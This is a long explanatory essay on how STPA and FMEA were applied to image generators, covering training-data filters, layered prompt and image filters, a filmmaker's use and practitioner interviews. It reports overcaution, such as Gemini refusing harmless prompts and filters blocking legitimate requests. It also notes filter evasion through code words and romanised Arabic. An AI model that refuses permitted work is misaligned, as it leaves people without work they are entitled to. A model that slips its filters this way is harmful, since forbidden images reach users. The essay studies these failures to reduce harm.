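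These studies make the finding less original but more credible, since they show that real language filters make this kind of mistake. The STPA and FMEA added an account of how the mistake affects people who use an image generator. The size of the effect is still unknown. The earlier studies used tweets, which are short and informal, while the captions in a training dataset may be closer to standard English. The studies also measured a dialect, not newly coined words.

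It is harder to judge whether the finding about late requirements is new. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the literature rarely discusses such problems because companies treat their internal processes as confidential. That is probably true, but it means that a problem missing from the literature may still be well known, and anyone who has worked on a large software project may find this one familiar. The interviews could not show whether the problem was already known either, because the interviewees had to leave out anything confidential. The finding is best treated as a possibility that a company should check, which would be useful even if every engineer already knew about it.

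According to the paper, it is hard to validate an analysis of failures that have not happened yet. Validation is easier for the language filter than for the two teams, because a company that keeps the captions its filter removes can read a sample of them, as the researchers did with the tweets in 2016. To check for late requirements, the company would have to compare the date of each requirement with the date training began.

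## Prompt filters, model and image filters in one product

An image generator can produce pictures that its developer does not want to show, even if the developer filtered the training data carefully, so developers also put filters around the finished model. In the second scope of *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani and colleagues analysed a public demo with such filters, like those from OpenAI and Stability AI. They assumed that the demo contains three models. A classifier checks the user's prompt for adult content. If the prompt passes, the text-to-image (T2I) model generates 16 images, and another classifier checks these before the user sees them.

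The demo can fail even when each of these models does well in its own test. For example, if a developer replaces the T2I model with one that follows prompts more closely, a suggestive prompt that used to produce a harmless picture might now produce an explicit one, even though the prompt filter has not changed.

### Three hazards and six control actions

The analysts kept the six losses from the first scope, from creativity (L1) to reputation (L6). They wrote new hazards because the system's goal had changed to providing a demo for public and creative use:

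- H1: The system produces a picture that differs from what the prompt asked for (L1, L3, L4, L5, L6).
- H2: The system produces no picture at all (L1, L2, L3, L4, L6).
- H3: The system produces an unsafe picture (L2, L3, L5, L6).

H2 and H3 conflict, since a filter that blocked every prompt would prevent H3 but guarantee H2. H3 also uses the word "unsafe", which Leveson and Thomas advise against. The paper explains "unsafe" as adult content, but it also lists demeaning stereotypes as a possible result of a failed filter, and a filter for adult content would not stop most of those.

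The control structure has two human controllers, the responsible ML team and the product team. Three automated controllers are below them: the prompt filter, the T2I model and the image filter. The responsible ML team has four of the six control actions. It sets the threshold of each existing filter and designs new filters for prompts and for images. The product team sets the model's design parameters when it fine-tunes the model for the demo. It also limits what the model can draw, such as the types of shapes and colours.

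From these actions the analysts derived 16 unsafe control actions (UCAs), of which they published eight.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible ML team | Does not update the prompt filter's old thresholds for this product | H2, H3 |
| Responsible ML team | Sets inappropriate thresholds for the prompt filter | H2, H3 |
| Responsible ML team | Designs new prompt filters too late for the launch | H3 |
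| Responsible ML team | Designs new prompt filters that block most of the prompts users want | H2 |
| Product team | Does not set suitable design parameters, so images are poor and do not match the prompt | H1 |
| Product team | Sets constraints that stop users from creating the images they want | H2 |
| Responsible ML team | Does not update the image filter's old thresholds for this product | H3 |
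| Responsible ML team | Provides new image filters too late | H3 |

Some of the links to hazards look incomplete. The analysis links old thresholds in the image filter only to H3, but a threshold that is too strict would also leave the user without a picture (H2).

It is also unclear who sets the thresholds. The table assigns them to the responsible ML team, but the supplement to *From Silos to Systems*, which describes the same case, mentions a UCA in which the product team fails to implement appropriate thresholds. In the supplement, Rismani and colleagues also give unclear ownership of the filter settings as one reason old thresholds stay in use. Their two accounts differ on who is responsible, which makes this reason more believable.

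### A filter that arrives after launch

In one of the UCAs, the product team releases the demo before the new prompt filters are ready. Suppose people start using the name of a fruit as a code word for a certain kind of sexual picture. The responsible ML team learns of this in March and starts building a filter. The demo launches in May, but the filter is not ready until June. For a month, anyone who types the code word gets past the prompt filter. The image filter may still catch the pictures, but it may fail too.

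The supplement suggests that such a delay may occur because the responsible ML team has too many reviews waiting, the development cycle is too short, or nobody has decided which product comes first. The product team then has to launch with old or incomplete safeguards.

This delay is easier to fix than a late requirement for the training data, because a company can add a prompt filter without retraining the model. But the company cannot recall pictures that users have already saved. The simplest requirement is that the demo must not launch until the filters are ready. However, releasing the demo is not one of the six control actions, so the analysis omits the decision that makes a late filter hazardous. Adding this action would allow a more direct UCA: "the product team launches the demo before the new filters are ready [H3]".

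### A filter that blocks too much

In another UCA, the new filters block most of the prompts that users want to enter. For example, an illustrator might need pictures for a leaflet about breast cancer screening. If the developers built the filter from prompts that had produced sexual images, and many of these contained the word "breast", the filter would reject her prompt. She might spend an hour trying a few synonyms and then give up, losing efficiency (L4) and perhaps creativity (L1).

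According to the study's FMEA, a filter may reject harmless combinations of words because they are correlated with harmful content. The supplement adds that overly strict filters might exclude prompts common in marginalised communities or in experimental art.

The word "most" makes the UCA less useful. A company would probably notice within hours if its demo rejected most prompts, but it could easily overlook a filter that rejects a few per cent of them, even if those prompts come mainly from one group of users.

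### Choosing a threshold

A typical prompt filter scores each prompt and blocks those that score above a threshold. Rismani and colleagues measure such a filter by two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of benign content it blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful content it lets through. Changing the threshold usually improves one rate and worsens the other.

The numbers in this example are invented. A demo receives 10,000 prompts, of which 200 are disallowed and 9,800 are benign.

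| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed prompts blocked | 180 | 120 |
| Disallowed prompts let through | 20 (10%) | 80 (40%) |
| Benign prompts blocked | 490 (5%) | 98 (1%) |
| Benign share of all blocked prompts | 73% | 45% |

Disallowed prompts are rare, so most of what the strict filter blocks is harmless. Compared with the loose threshold, it stops 60 more disallowed prompts and blocks 392 more benign ones, or about 6.5 for each additional disallowed prompt. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the images being prevented. Almost any number of wrongly blocked prompts would be acceptable to prevent sexual images of children, but the same ratio would be hard to justify for mild nudity in a tool for artists.

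The average also doesn't show who gets blocked. Suppose that 1,000 of the benign prompts are in one dialect, and that these account for 200 of the 490 wrongly blocked prompts. The false-positive rate is then 20% for this dialect and about 3.3% (290 out of 8,800) for everyone else. A responsible ML team that sees only the average of 5% might reasonably approve the threshold, even though speakers of the dialect get a much worse product. A useful UCA for this quality-of-service harm would be "the responsible ML team sets a threshold at which the filter blocks one dialect's benign prompts six times as often as others [H2]". To detect the problem, the team would need test prompts written by speakers of the dialect.

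The right threshold for the prompt filter also depends on the image filter, so a team that sets either filter's threshold without knowing how the other filter performs could easily choose badly. Suppose the image filter catches three quarters of the disallowed images that reach it and wrongly blocks 1% of benign requests. With the loose prompt threshold, 80 disallowed prompts get through, and the image filter stops 60 of the results. That leaves 20, the same number that gets past the strict prompt filter on its own, but the two filters together wrongly block only about 195 benign requests instead of 490. This calculation assumes that the image filter is equally good at catching whatever the prompt filter misses, which may be optimistic. The company also has to pay to generate the images that the image filter then blocks.

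### Results that never reach the product team

The product team fine-tunes the T2I model and sets its constraints, but the control structure has no feedback loop that shows that team the results of the filters the responsible ML team designed. Rismani and colleagues identify this gap as a possible cause of an incorrect model constraint.

Suppose the product team fine-tunes the model on fashion photography to make people look more attractive. As a side effect, the model now draws swimmers in very little clothing, and the image filter blocks a third of the pictures for prompts about swimming. The product team's own tests show attractive pictures, so in its process model the fine-tuning worked. The responsible ML team sees the blocked pictures but does not control the model. It can loosen the filter, which would let through some pictures that should be blocked, or leave the filter as it is and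 keep blocking pictures that swimmers and their coaches ask for. Correcting the fine-tuning would be better, but only the product team can do that. A weekly report of how often the image filter blocks pictures for each type of prompt would probably be enough to alert the product team.

The analysts call their diagram a potential configuration, so a real company may not have this gap, but it would cost little to check.

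### Arabic in Latin letters

For the FMEA, the analysts treated each of the three models as a sub-system with one function and found 14 failure modes. Some seem purely technical, such as slow image generation, which mainly threatens the company's reputation. Other failures affect groups unequally. For example, a filter that follows only one group's social norms may work badly for another group.

The published scores cover three failures of the prompt filter. The filter may miss inappropriate words because nobody has updated it, or it may work for English but miss Arabic written in Latin letters, as people often write it in text messages. Both failures have a Risk Priority Number of 294. The third failure, rejecting appropriate prompts, has a score of 245. The analysts gave it a higher severity than the other two, 7 instead of 6, and it ranks lower only because they expected it to occur less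 often.

The plan is for the product team to detect all three failures by monitoring user feedback. This may work for wrongful rejections, because some of the people affected will complain. It is a poor way to find the Arabic problem, since a person who types a disallowed prompt and gets the picture has no reason to report it. The detection score of 7 out of 10 therefore seems too optimistic.

The table attributes this failure to a filter that allows non-English words. Blocking such words would shut out everyone who writes harmless prompts in Arabic this way. FMEA lists the leak and the wrongful rejection in separate rows, each with its own score, so an analyst could easily fix one and worsen the other. In the STPA, hazards H2 and H3 make the conflict easier to see. A better remedy than blocking would be to train and test the filter on prompts from Arabic speakers.

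### A newer set of filters

Image generators have changed since 2023, but the basic sequence of checks is the same. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), a language model first checks whether a request violates OpenAI's policies. If the request passes, a "safety reasoning model" checks the text and any uploaded pictures before generation, then the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for version 2.6.

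OpenAI's product differs from the study's diagram in several ways. The same safety model checks both the input and the output, whereas the study assumed a separate classifier for each. If this model misclassifies some kind of content, it could make the same mistake in both checks. Users can also upload pictures for editing, so OpenAI analyses the picture and the prompt together. This makes sense because a holiday photo of a colleague and the instruction "remove the coat and the shirt" may each look harmless alone. For biological risks, human reviewers work alongside the automated systems, and OpenAI sometimes suspends accounts. The study's diagram for this scope has no user who could be suspended.

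OpenAI also reports that it trains the safety model to address collected feedback and studies how harms occur in the live product. This provides at least part of the missing feedback loop, though the card does not state whether the people who train the image model see what the filters block. The UCA about old thresholds is still relevant because the filters for version 2.5 build on those for 2.0, which build on those for 1.5, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). OpenAI added safeguards for new risks in version 2.5, but an inherited filter can still contain settings that nobody has reconsidered.

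Another difference is who decides how strict the filters are. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post by OpenAI's head of model behaviour, explains that when the company launched image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, it was starting to replace general refusals on sensitive subjects with narrower rules, meant to stop only what could do actual harm. Both the filters and the model have to follow this policy, so the study's control structure would need a controller above the two teams to set it.

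To test version 2.5, OpenAI used prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With one of the product's two models, 77.0% of these prompts led to a safe image, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a forbidden image that a user would have seen. The rate of forbidden images was 1.64% for version 2.0, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rate ranged from zero for extremism to 2.86% for prompts about wrongdoing. Because OpenAI designed the prompts to be difficult, forbidden images are probably much rarer in ordinary use.

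These figures concern H3. The card gives no figure for H2, such as how often the filters block legitimate requests, and does not break down the results by language or dialect. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any group has a false-positive rate like the 20% in the invented example.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) gave figures for both kinds of error. OpenAI turned thousands of conversations in which testers had tried to get around the safeguards into an automated evaluation. With prompt and output blocking alone, the system avoided forbidden output 95.5% of the time and complied with 94.1% of permitted requests. When the chat model could also refuse requests, the first figure rose to 97.1%, but the second fell to 85.6%. Ordinary users probably met fewer refusals than these adversarial testers, but the test shows that the trade-off in the invented example also exists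 in a real product. It would be useful if OpenAI still published both figures.

### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024 Google suspended its Gemini chatbot's feature for generating images of people, about three weeks after launching it. Gizmodo (2024) reports outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to depict white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke".

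Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, gives two causes in the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not produce players of only one ethnicity, but the tuning did not account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model also became much more cautious over time than Google had intended, and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

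Rismani and colleagues published their study before this feature existed, so this comparison is not theirs. The tuning fits fairly well under one of their control actions, in which the product team sets the model's design parameters for a specific application. A UCA might be "the product team tunes the generator to vary people's ethnicity when the prompt specifies a historical setting [H1]". But H1 would have to cover what a prompt implies as well as what it states, because a picture of a Black man in a German uniform matches the words "a German soldier in 1943" even though it is historically misleading.

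The list of hazards also contains no reason for the tuning. In the first scope, one hazard was a dataset that lacks diversity. The second scope has no equivalent, and a generator that draws every doctor as a white man would still create images that match their prompts. An analyst could add "the system shows a narrow range of people when the prompt leaves this open" as H4. The generator could satisfy the constraints from both H1 and H4 by varying people when the prompt leaves their appearance open and following the prompt when it does not. Raghavan says Google wanted almost exactly this combination. If Google's engineers had written down both constraints, they might have been more likely to test both.

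The excessive caution led to H2, but the study's diagram does not show where it arose. In the published UCAs, excessive blocking comes from a filter or from constraints set by the product team, whereas Raghavan blames the model. Google built Gemini's image feature on a separate image generator, Imagen 2, and Raghavan does not specify whether the chatbot or the generator refused the prompts, or which of them Google had tuned. The diagram has no chat model between the user and the image generator. OpenAI's figures from 2025 show that such a model can refuse a request, so the diagram would need another automated controller.

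Raghavan's phrase "over time" suggests another cause. In adapting STPA to AI, *From Silos to Systems* adds a type of loss scenario in which retraining, updates or wider use change a system faster than its safeguards change. Increasing caution could be an example, but Raghavan does not say whether it developed before or after the launch.

Feedback also seems to have been inadequate. The complaints came from the public after the launch, and Raghavan promised that Google would test the feature extensively before turning it back on. He did not describe the earlier tests. In one possible loss scenario, those tests measured variety for ordinary prompts, such as a person walking a dog, and included few historical ones. The product team would then have wrongly believed that more variety always made the pictures better.

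These UCAs and scenarios are much easier to write after the event, but STPA does require an analyst to ask in what context a control action would be hazardous. Asking when it would be wrong to show a range of people could have led to the Viking example. It is impossible to know whether an analyst would have thought of it in 2023.

Google deliberately accepted H2 for many users in order to stop H1 when it turned off images of people. That was probably the right decision, but the diagram can't represent it, because none of the six control actions lets anyone launch or withdraw the product. A company using this control structure should add launch and withdrawal as control actions, and decide in advance who can take them and on what evidence.

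## A filmmaker using an image generator, and what STPA found beside FMEA

The third scope of *Beyond the ML Model* covers an artist's use of the image generator. Rismani and colleagues imagined a filmmaker who uses a text-to-image (T2I) demo to make a storyboard, a series of pictures that shows a client how their video will look. They drew on their workshops, where all the artists said they used such demos to visualise ideas, communicate with collaborators and think creatively.

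The filmmaker's workflow has seven steps:

1. She brainstorms ideas for a storyboard that advertises the product.
2. She writes prompts that represent these ideas.
3. She enters the prompts into the demo.
4. The demo generates images.
5. She selects images for the storyboard.
6. She shows the storyboard to the client or to collaborators.
7. She works in their feedback and repeats the process until the storyboard is right.

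The FMEA covered only steps 3 to 5. The STPA had a wider boundary, from the client's instructions to the people who watch the finished video.

### Three hazards and nine unsafe control actions

The analysts kept the six losses from the other scopes, from creativity (L1) to reputation (L6), and wrote three new hazards:

- H1: The filmmaker is unable to make any video (L1, L3, L6).
- H2: The filmmaker is unable to meet the client's requirements for the video (L1, L3, L5, L6).
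- H3: The video spreads false and harmful information (L2, L3, L5, L6).

None of these hazards leads to the loss of efficiency (L4), although the artists had named an efficient creative process as one of their values. A filmmaker who gets a usable picture on her sixtieth attempt has lost a day, but no hazard has occurred because she can still finish the video and please the client. The list of losses was based on what artists and developers valued. Clients and viewers were not asked, even though both are stakeholders in this scope.

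The control structure has three human controllers (the client, the filmmaker and the viewer) and two automated ones (the demo and the finished video). The analysts examined three control actions: the client gives the filmmaker requirements, goals and an intended audience; the filmmaker gives prompts to the demo; and the video sends viewers a message, such as a call to action.

The video is a strange choice of controller because it cannot decide anything. The filmmaker and the client decide what it contains and whether to release it. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues mention the decision to publish as a point where someone can stop harmful content, but they do not include publication among the three control actions.

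The analysts found nine unsafe control actions (UCAs). The table gives them in shortened form, with their links to the three hazards above.

| Source | Unsafe control action | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Does not give clear requirements | H1, H2 |
| Client | Gives requirements that are too restrictive | H1, H2, H3 |
| Client | Gives the requirements later than expected | H1, H2 |
| Filmmaker | Cannot provide prompts because the demo blocks them | H1, H2, H3 |
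| Filmmaker | Provides prompts that do not produce interesting images | H1, H2, H3 |
| Filmmaker | Provides prompts with the words in the wrong order for the demo | H1, H2, H3 |
| Filmmaker | Stops after the first few prompts fail | H1, H2, H3 |
| Video | Sends a call to action that is unclear | H2 |
| Video | Sends a call to action that could cause unsafe behaviour and spread misinformation | None |

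The published table also has a column for a fourth hazard, H4, which the paper never defines. H4 is the only hazard marked for the misleading call to action, although H3 describes that case almost exactly. *From Silos to Systems* lists only three hazards and links harmful misreadings of the video to H3, which makes more sense. The links in the published table are therefore not very reliable.

### A late brief, a blocked prompt and a dangerous picture

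A hypothetical commission shows how three of these UCAs could lead to losses. A county health office wants a short video about using portable generators during power cuts. The generators' engines give off carbon monoxide, an odorless gas that can kill people in their sleep.

The filmmaker has to present her storyboard on Friday and spends the week generating pictures of large brick houses. On Thursday the office tells her that the video is for people in mobile homes. Most of her pictures are now useless, and she either misses the deadline or presents a storyboard that does not meet the requirements (H2). In a possible loss scenario, the office believes that a late change takes no time because the demo produces a picture in seconds. Its process model leaves out the hours she spends writing prompts and choosing between the results.

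Rismani and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, the literature had not discussed the client's role in how artists use these demos. They may be right, but late instructions are a familiar problem for anyone who works for clients. The arrow from client to filmmaker also suggests that the client gives orders and the filmmaker carries them out, whereas many clients and artists work out a brief together. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to describe this kind of joint decision in terms of control and feedback.

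For one scene, the filmmaker needs a couple asleep in their bedroom while the gas drifts in. She types "a couple in bed", and the adult-content filter rejects it. The published UCA lists her as the source because she does not provide a prompt. The matching constraint would require her to provide one, which she is already trying to do. The analysis of the filters covers much the same problem but lists the responsible ML team as the source, because it designs a filter that blocks too much. That version is more useful because the team can change the filter. Connecting the two analyses would require a way for the filmmaker to report the wrongful rejection to the team.

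The UCA about word order also puts the responsibility on the user. The filmmaker arguably has a wrong process model of how the demo interprets a sentence, and a short guide might correct it. But the developer could also build a demo that handles ordinary word order, and this control structure does not include the developer.

After losing the bedroom scene, the filmmaker asks for a generator outside a mobile home. The demo draws one running on the porch, beside an open window. Exhaust can drift in through the window, but neither she nor the press officer who approves the storyboard knows this, and the picture looks sensible because the generator is outdoors. The finished video ends with the words "Get your generator ready before the storm", and some viewers copy what they saw. This scenario suggests one way a blocked prompt could lead to H3, a link the analysts marked but did not explain.

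A better UCA for this case would name someone who can prevent the harm, as in "the health office releases the video while it shows a generator beside an open window [H3]". This UCA leads easily to the requirement that someone who knows about carbon monoxide check every picture before release.

### When only some artists have the problem

The FMEA of steps 3 to 5 produced 11 failure modes. Some concern the prompts, for example when an artist cannot use her native language or can use only a limited set of words. Others concern the images, which may be poor, unsafe or different from what the artist needed. Rismani and colleagues regard most of these as performance problems, but point out that they become social and ethical problems when only certain groups experience them.

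Suppose two filmmakers compete for the same job, a film about a folk music festival. One needs a picture of a man playing a guitar, which the demo draws correctly. The other needs a morin khuur, the Mongolian horse-head fiddle, and the demo keeps giving her a violin with a horse printed on it. Each bad picture is an ordinary technical failure, but she has the same trouble with most subjects from her own culture. Her storyboards take longer and look worse, and clients start choosing someone else. This is a quality-of-service harm, and over time it could exclude her from this kind of work.

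A single FMEA score can hide such a harm. With invented scores of 7 for severity, 2 for occurrence (because the failure is rare among all users) and 7 for detection, the Risk Priority Number is 98. If the analyst scores the failure only for artists who work with Mongolian subjects, occurrence might be 9, and the number rises to 441. An analyst should therefore score a failure separately for each group it might affect. In the STPA, the UCA about prompts that do not produce interesting images is also too general. Its context would have to include the subject of the prompt, such as the Mongolian instrument the filmmaker asks for.

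The claim that this finding is new looks doubtful. Rismani and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, failures to generate images of cultural concepts had not been discussed before. But their analysis of the filters mentions poor images for prompts outside the dominant culture and cites recent literature on quality-of-service harms from image generators. They also describe a UCA in which the models work well for artists from particular socioeconomic conditions, but omit it from the list of nine that they present as complete. *From Silos to Systems*, which returns to the filmmaker's case, does include loss scenarios in which artists from marginalised backgrounds get worse images because of biased training. This mechanism is plausible, but the study did not measure image quality for different groups.

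### When the harm is intended

In another failure mode, the artist selects images that could harm a particular audience. Rismani and colleagues add that whether this is a failure depends on the artist's intention, since some art is meant to be politically provocative.

A peace charity might commission a film about the bombing of a city, and the filmmaker might choose a generated picture of a dead child because she wants to upset viewers. The FMEA table lists the effect of this failure mode as dissatisfaction with the images, and its causes as safety filters not working as desired and problems in training. This entry does not fit the case, because the filmmaker is satisfied with the picture. The picture may hurt viewers, but the table records no effect on them.

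STPA could handle this better, since a viewer's loss can count regardless of what the artist intended. However, none of the six losses clearly belongs to viewers. H3 also combines false and harmful information, even though a realistic picture of a wounded child can distress people without deceiving them, and a picture of a politician dressed as a clown is false but deceives nobody.

Two separate hazards would be clearer: "viewers take an invented scene for a record of a real event" and "viewers see distressing pictures without warning". The charity could avoid both with a caption and a warning, and the film could still be as upsetting as the filmmaker wants. But a picture that demeans an ethnic group can hurt its members even with a warning, so someone would still have to decide whether the artistic purpose justifies it.

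The demo's developer has less information than the filmmaker. The same prompt could come from her or from someone faking news of a massacre, and a filter that checks only the prompt has to treat them alike. A strict filter would prevent both the hoax and the film. Shelby, Rismani and Rostamzadeh (2024), in *Generative AI in Creative Practice*, found that artists considered the models themselves harmed when companies limited what the models could do or engineers removed their glitches. The artists wanted more transparency and a share in governing the models. Their request is reasonable, but people who view or appear in the pictures also have an interest in the rules.

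### Forty-seven findings each

Across the three scopes, the two methods produced the same total number of entries. The last two columns give the number of entries in the paper's tables.

| Scope | UCAs (STPA) | Failure modes (FMEA) | UCAs in tables | Failure modes in tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 | 2 | 3 |
| Combining the model with filters | 16 | 14 | 8 | 3 |
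| A filmmaker's use | 9 | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 47 | 47 | 19 | 9 |

Rismani and colleagues claim only "50+" hazards and failures, although the lists add up to 94. They do not explain the figure, but overlap between the lists may account for some of the difference. The equal totals mean very little, because one analyst might write "the filter removes the wrong data" as a single entry while another splits it into three.

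STPA and FMEA found many of the same problems, including filters that remove too much or too little, the loss of new English words, harmless prompts that the demo rejects, and images that do not match what the user wanted. Most of these concern a technical component that works poorly.

The findings unique to STPA mostly concern relations between people or teams. They include filtering requirements that reach the product team too late, results from the image filter that the product team never sees, and a client's vague or late instructions.

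In the filmmaker's case, however, the FMEA had little chance of finding the problems with the client, because the analysts left out steps 6 and 7 of the workflow to simplify the exercise. In those steps, the filmmaker shows the client the storyboard and uses the feedback. An analyst who asked how step 6 could fail would probably have thought of a client who replies late or unclearly.

FMEA also found problems missing from the published UCAs, such as slow image generation and a prompt filter that fails on Arabic in Latin letters. The most interesting involves selecting images. The FMEA examined this because it is step 5 of the workflow, but the filmmaker's only control action in the STPA is entering prompts, so no UCA covers her choice of the picture of the generator beside the open window. The analysts could have added "select images" as a control action, just as they could have added the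 client to the FMEA.

### Steps and scores

Rismani and colleagues considered FMEA especially thorough for analyzing processes, because it makes people look closely at each step of their own work. The engineers who filter the training data could do an FMEA themselves, since they already know the steps. STPA needs someone with a wider view of the models and teams. The paper recommends starting STPA before FMEA, because relations between the parts of a system are often harder to change than the parts themselves.

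FMEA's other advantage is that it ranks its findings. An unranked list of 22 UCAs is little help to a team with time to fix only five problems. But the ranking is less exact than it looks. In the analysis of the prompt filter, wrongly rejected prompts rank below the two other published failures, but one more point for occurrence would have tied all three. The paper gives no scores for the filmmaker's case.

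The calculation itself is also open to objection. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain that the three scores are ordinal, so they show order but not distance. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of the scores has no clear meaning. The effect of one extra point also depends on the other scores. A severity of 3 with other scores of 8 and 8 gives 192, as does a severity of 8 with other scores of 3 and 8. Raising severity by one point takes the first product to 256 but the second only to 216. The numbers can still help a team start discussing priorities, provided that nobody treats a small difference as meaningful.

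### Why the totals cannot settle which method is better

The results cannot show which method is better, and the study was not designed to do so. As with the training data, one person led the work with both methods, so neither list is independent of the other. The analysts also describe many of their lists as non-exhaustive, so an item may be missing from a list because the method cannot find it or because the analyst stopped before reaching it. They compared their findings with the literature but not with later incidents, so it is unknown which of the 94 entries describe something that happens in practice.

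Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, carry out the analysis and compare their lists. This would show how much the results depend on the analyst. For a fair comparison of the methods, separate teams would also need the same information, boundary and amount of time.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) came closer to this in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups and had them apply STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, an older method that works backwards from an accident to its causes. The systems were train doors, anti-lock brakes and a device that warns pilots of a possible collision. STPA produced more distinct software safety requirements but took longer. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand. The experiment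 counted requirements, so it can't show whether the additional ones would have prevented any accidents.

By contrast, *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, by Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, reports similar results from applying both methods to the same system for avoiding collisions ahead of a car. The evidence from engineering is therefore mixed, and none of these systems involves harms like the exclusion of an artist. The evidence gives some reason to expect that STPA will find more and take longer, but not that it will always find more.

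Such lists can be checked against real incidents, as hospital studies have done. Shebl and colleagues had two teams do separate FMEAs of how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, then compared the results with 22 relevant incident reports from a three-year period before the analyses. The teams had foreseen the type of problem in 13 of the 22. Seven of the other nine were about omitted doses, which neither team had listed. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, the local FMEA had not anticipated 13 of 38 incidents.

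A company with an image generator could do the same with complaints from users, wrongly blocked prompts and harmful pictures that got through. It should also ask artists who have stopped using the product. The filmmaker who could not get a picture of a horse-head fiddle may never have filed a complaint, so a complaint log would make her problem look rarer than it is.

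## What thirty practitioners said about using STPA and FMEA

Researchers carried out the analyses of the image generator, and the people who build such products only supplied information. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues had already asked 30 practitioners whether STPA and FMEA might suit their work, which dealt with the social and ethical risks of machine learning (ML) at technology companies. The practitioners gave first reactions after an introduction of about five minutes to each method, and did not carry out either one for the study.

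### Who took part and what they saw

The participants came from six companies, four of them large multinationals, and most lived in North America. Four of the study's researchers listed candidates they knew through networking, publications or conference talks, and participants could then recommend others. Eleven participants were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers (such as ethics reviewers), eight were managers and two were engineers. All had been in their jobs for at least a year. The systems they had assessed included recommenders and text-to-image models.

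The sample is probably biased towards the methods, because the thirty practitioners already work on reducing harm. Only two are engineers, although engineers would have to explain how the system works and make many of the changes.

Rismani conducted all the interviews between June and August 2022, and most lasted about an hour. The first part covered current practice. In the second part, Rismani explained FMEA with the example of a car tyre and STPA with the example of a new surgical technique. An FMEA of a tyre might list a slow puncture as a failure mode and score it. An STPA of the operation might start from the death of a patient and ask what happens if the surgeon begins a step too early. (These details are invented.)

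Participants then had about ten minutes per method to discuss its pros and cons and talk through how they would use it on an ML system they had assessed before. Rismani alternated the order of the methods. Time ran out for FMEA in one interview and for STPA in another, so 29 people discussed each method.

Participants could judge in ten minutes whether a method sounded sensible, but not whether it worked. None of them had expertise in safety engineering. The paper rarely gives the number of participants who held a view. It uses words such as "many" and "some" or quotes one person, so it is often hard to tell how common a view was.

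### How they managed risk in 2022

Participants defined social and ethical risks as harms to users or society, as breaches of a company's published AI principles or, less often, as violations of human rights. One product manager said that sociologists tend to think about harm, while engineers tend to think about failure. Participants wanted clearer definitions, but many also valued some flexibility for new technologies, whose harms might not fit a strict definition.

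Participants usually began an assessment by listing possible harms, which they drew from the literature, brainstorming and questions written inside the company. They wanted to involve affected communities but could do so only when they had the resources. Engineers and computer scientists also ran tests, for example to compare a model's performance across social groups. Some managers reviewed how product teams worked and suggested improvements. Participants from four of the six companies said their company had a formal ethics review team or programme.

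Participants had no rigorous way to find harms after a launch, so they relied on users, the media or outside auditors to report them, much as happened with the disturbing videos on YouTube Kids.

Companies did not always fix the risks that people found. The ethicists and social scientists who found risks often worked outside the product team and had to persuade it to act. Some fixes could take months or years, and there were no clear guidelines on which were essential, so the choice depended on the product team's priorities and resources. Responsibilities were also unclear. One product manager did not know whether researchers or product managers should check that a test dataset was representative. In terms of Leveson's conditions for control, the ethicists and social scientists could observe some of the problems but had little power to act on them.

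### Reactions to FMEA

Many participants liked FMEA's ordered steps, and a few said it resembled exercises they already did. Participants had little trouble suggesting how to start. One divided a food-tracking product into functions such as logging food and informing the user, and another proposed using the stages of development, from collecting data to deployment. An ethics analyst gave a good example of a failure mode, a chatbot responding unfavourably to postcodes it identifies as poor.

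Participants expected more difficulty with the model itself. One research scientist pointed out that a large model does not have a separate part for each function, so an analyst cannot easily divide it up. Participants also doubted that they could identify every failure mode of a new technology.

A more general criticism was that FMEA offers no systematic way to think about how people interact with a system. Another research scientist called it "very agnostic to the socio-technical context at first glance". Many participants suggested combining FMEA with a deep understanding of the relevant social issues. This seems right, because an analyst who does not know that postcodes can indicate poverty would probably never think of the chatbot's failure.

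Participants also asked whether the effect of a failure should reflect the interests of the company, the users or society. The answer can change the ranking. Suppose a letting agency uses the chatbot, and an analyst scores the failure 5 for occurrence and 7 for detection. If the agency expects only a few complaints, it might give a severity of 3, for a Risk Priority Number of 105. A tenant who loses the chance of a flat might give a severity of 8, which raises the number to 280. An analyst should at least record whose interests the severity score reflects.

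The occurrence score is also hard to justify. One research scientist, discussing risk assessment in general, said that you may not know whether a future harm is 10% or 90% likely. STPA avoids this problem by not using probabilities.

### Reactions to STPA

Many participants liked that STPA begins with stakeholders, values and losses. A product manager said this made the method more "user oriented". One research scientist thought STPA would reveal new routes to harm and several places to intervene, and another would use it to study how an ML system fits into a larger decision. Participants also liked STPA's list of the four ways a control action can be unsafe. Some thought that unsafe control actions (UCAs) corresponded to design choices, so they wanted to do the analysis early, while the design could still change.

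Participants had mixed views of the control structure. One thought it would help limit an analysis that might otherwise keep expanding, but others did not know where to draw the boundary. They suggested modelling either the company's internal processes or people's interaction with the product, and asked how a diagram could include ecological harm. An ethicist warned that analysts would have to choose proxies for social phenomena, and that these would be inadequate. The later analysis of the filmmaker partly supports this warning, since joint decisions were hard to represent.

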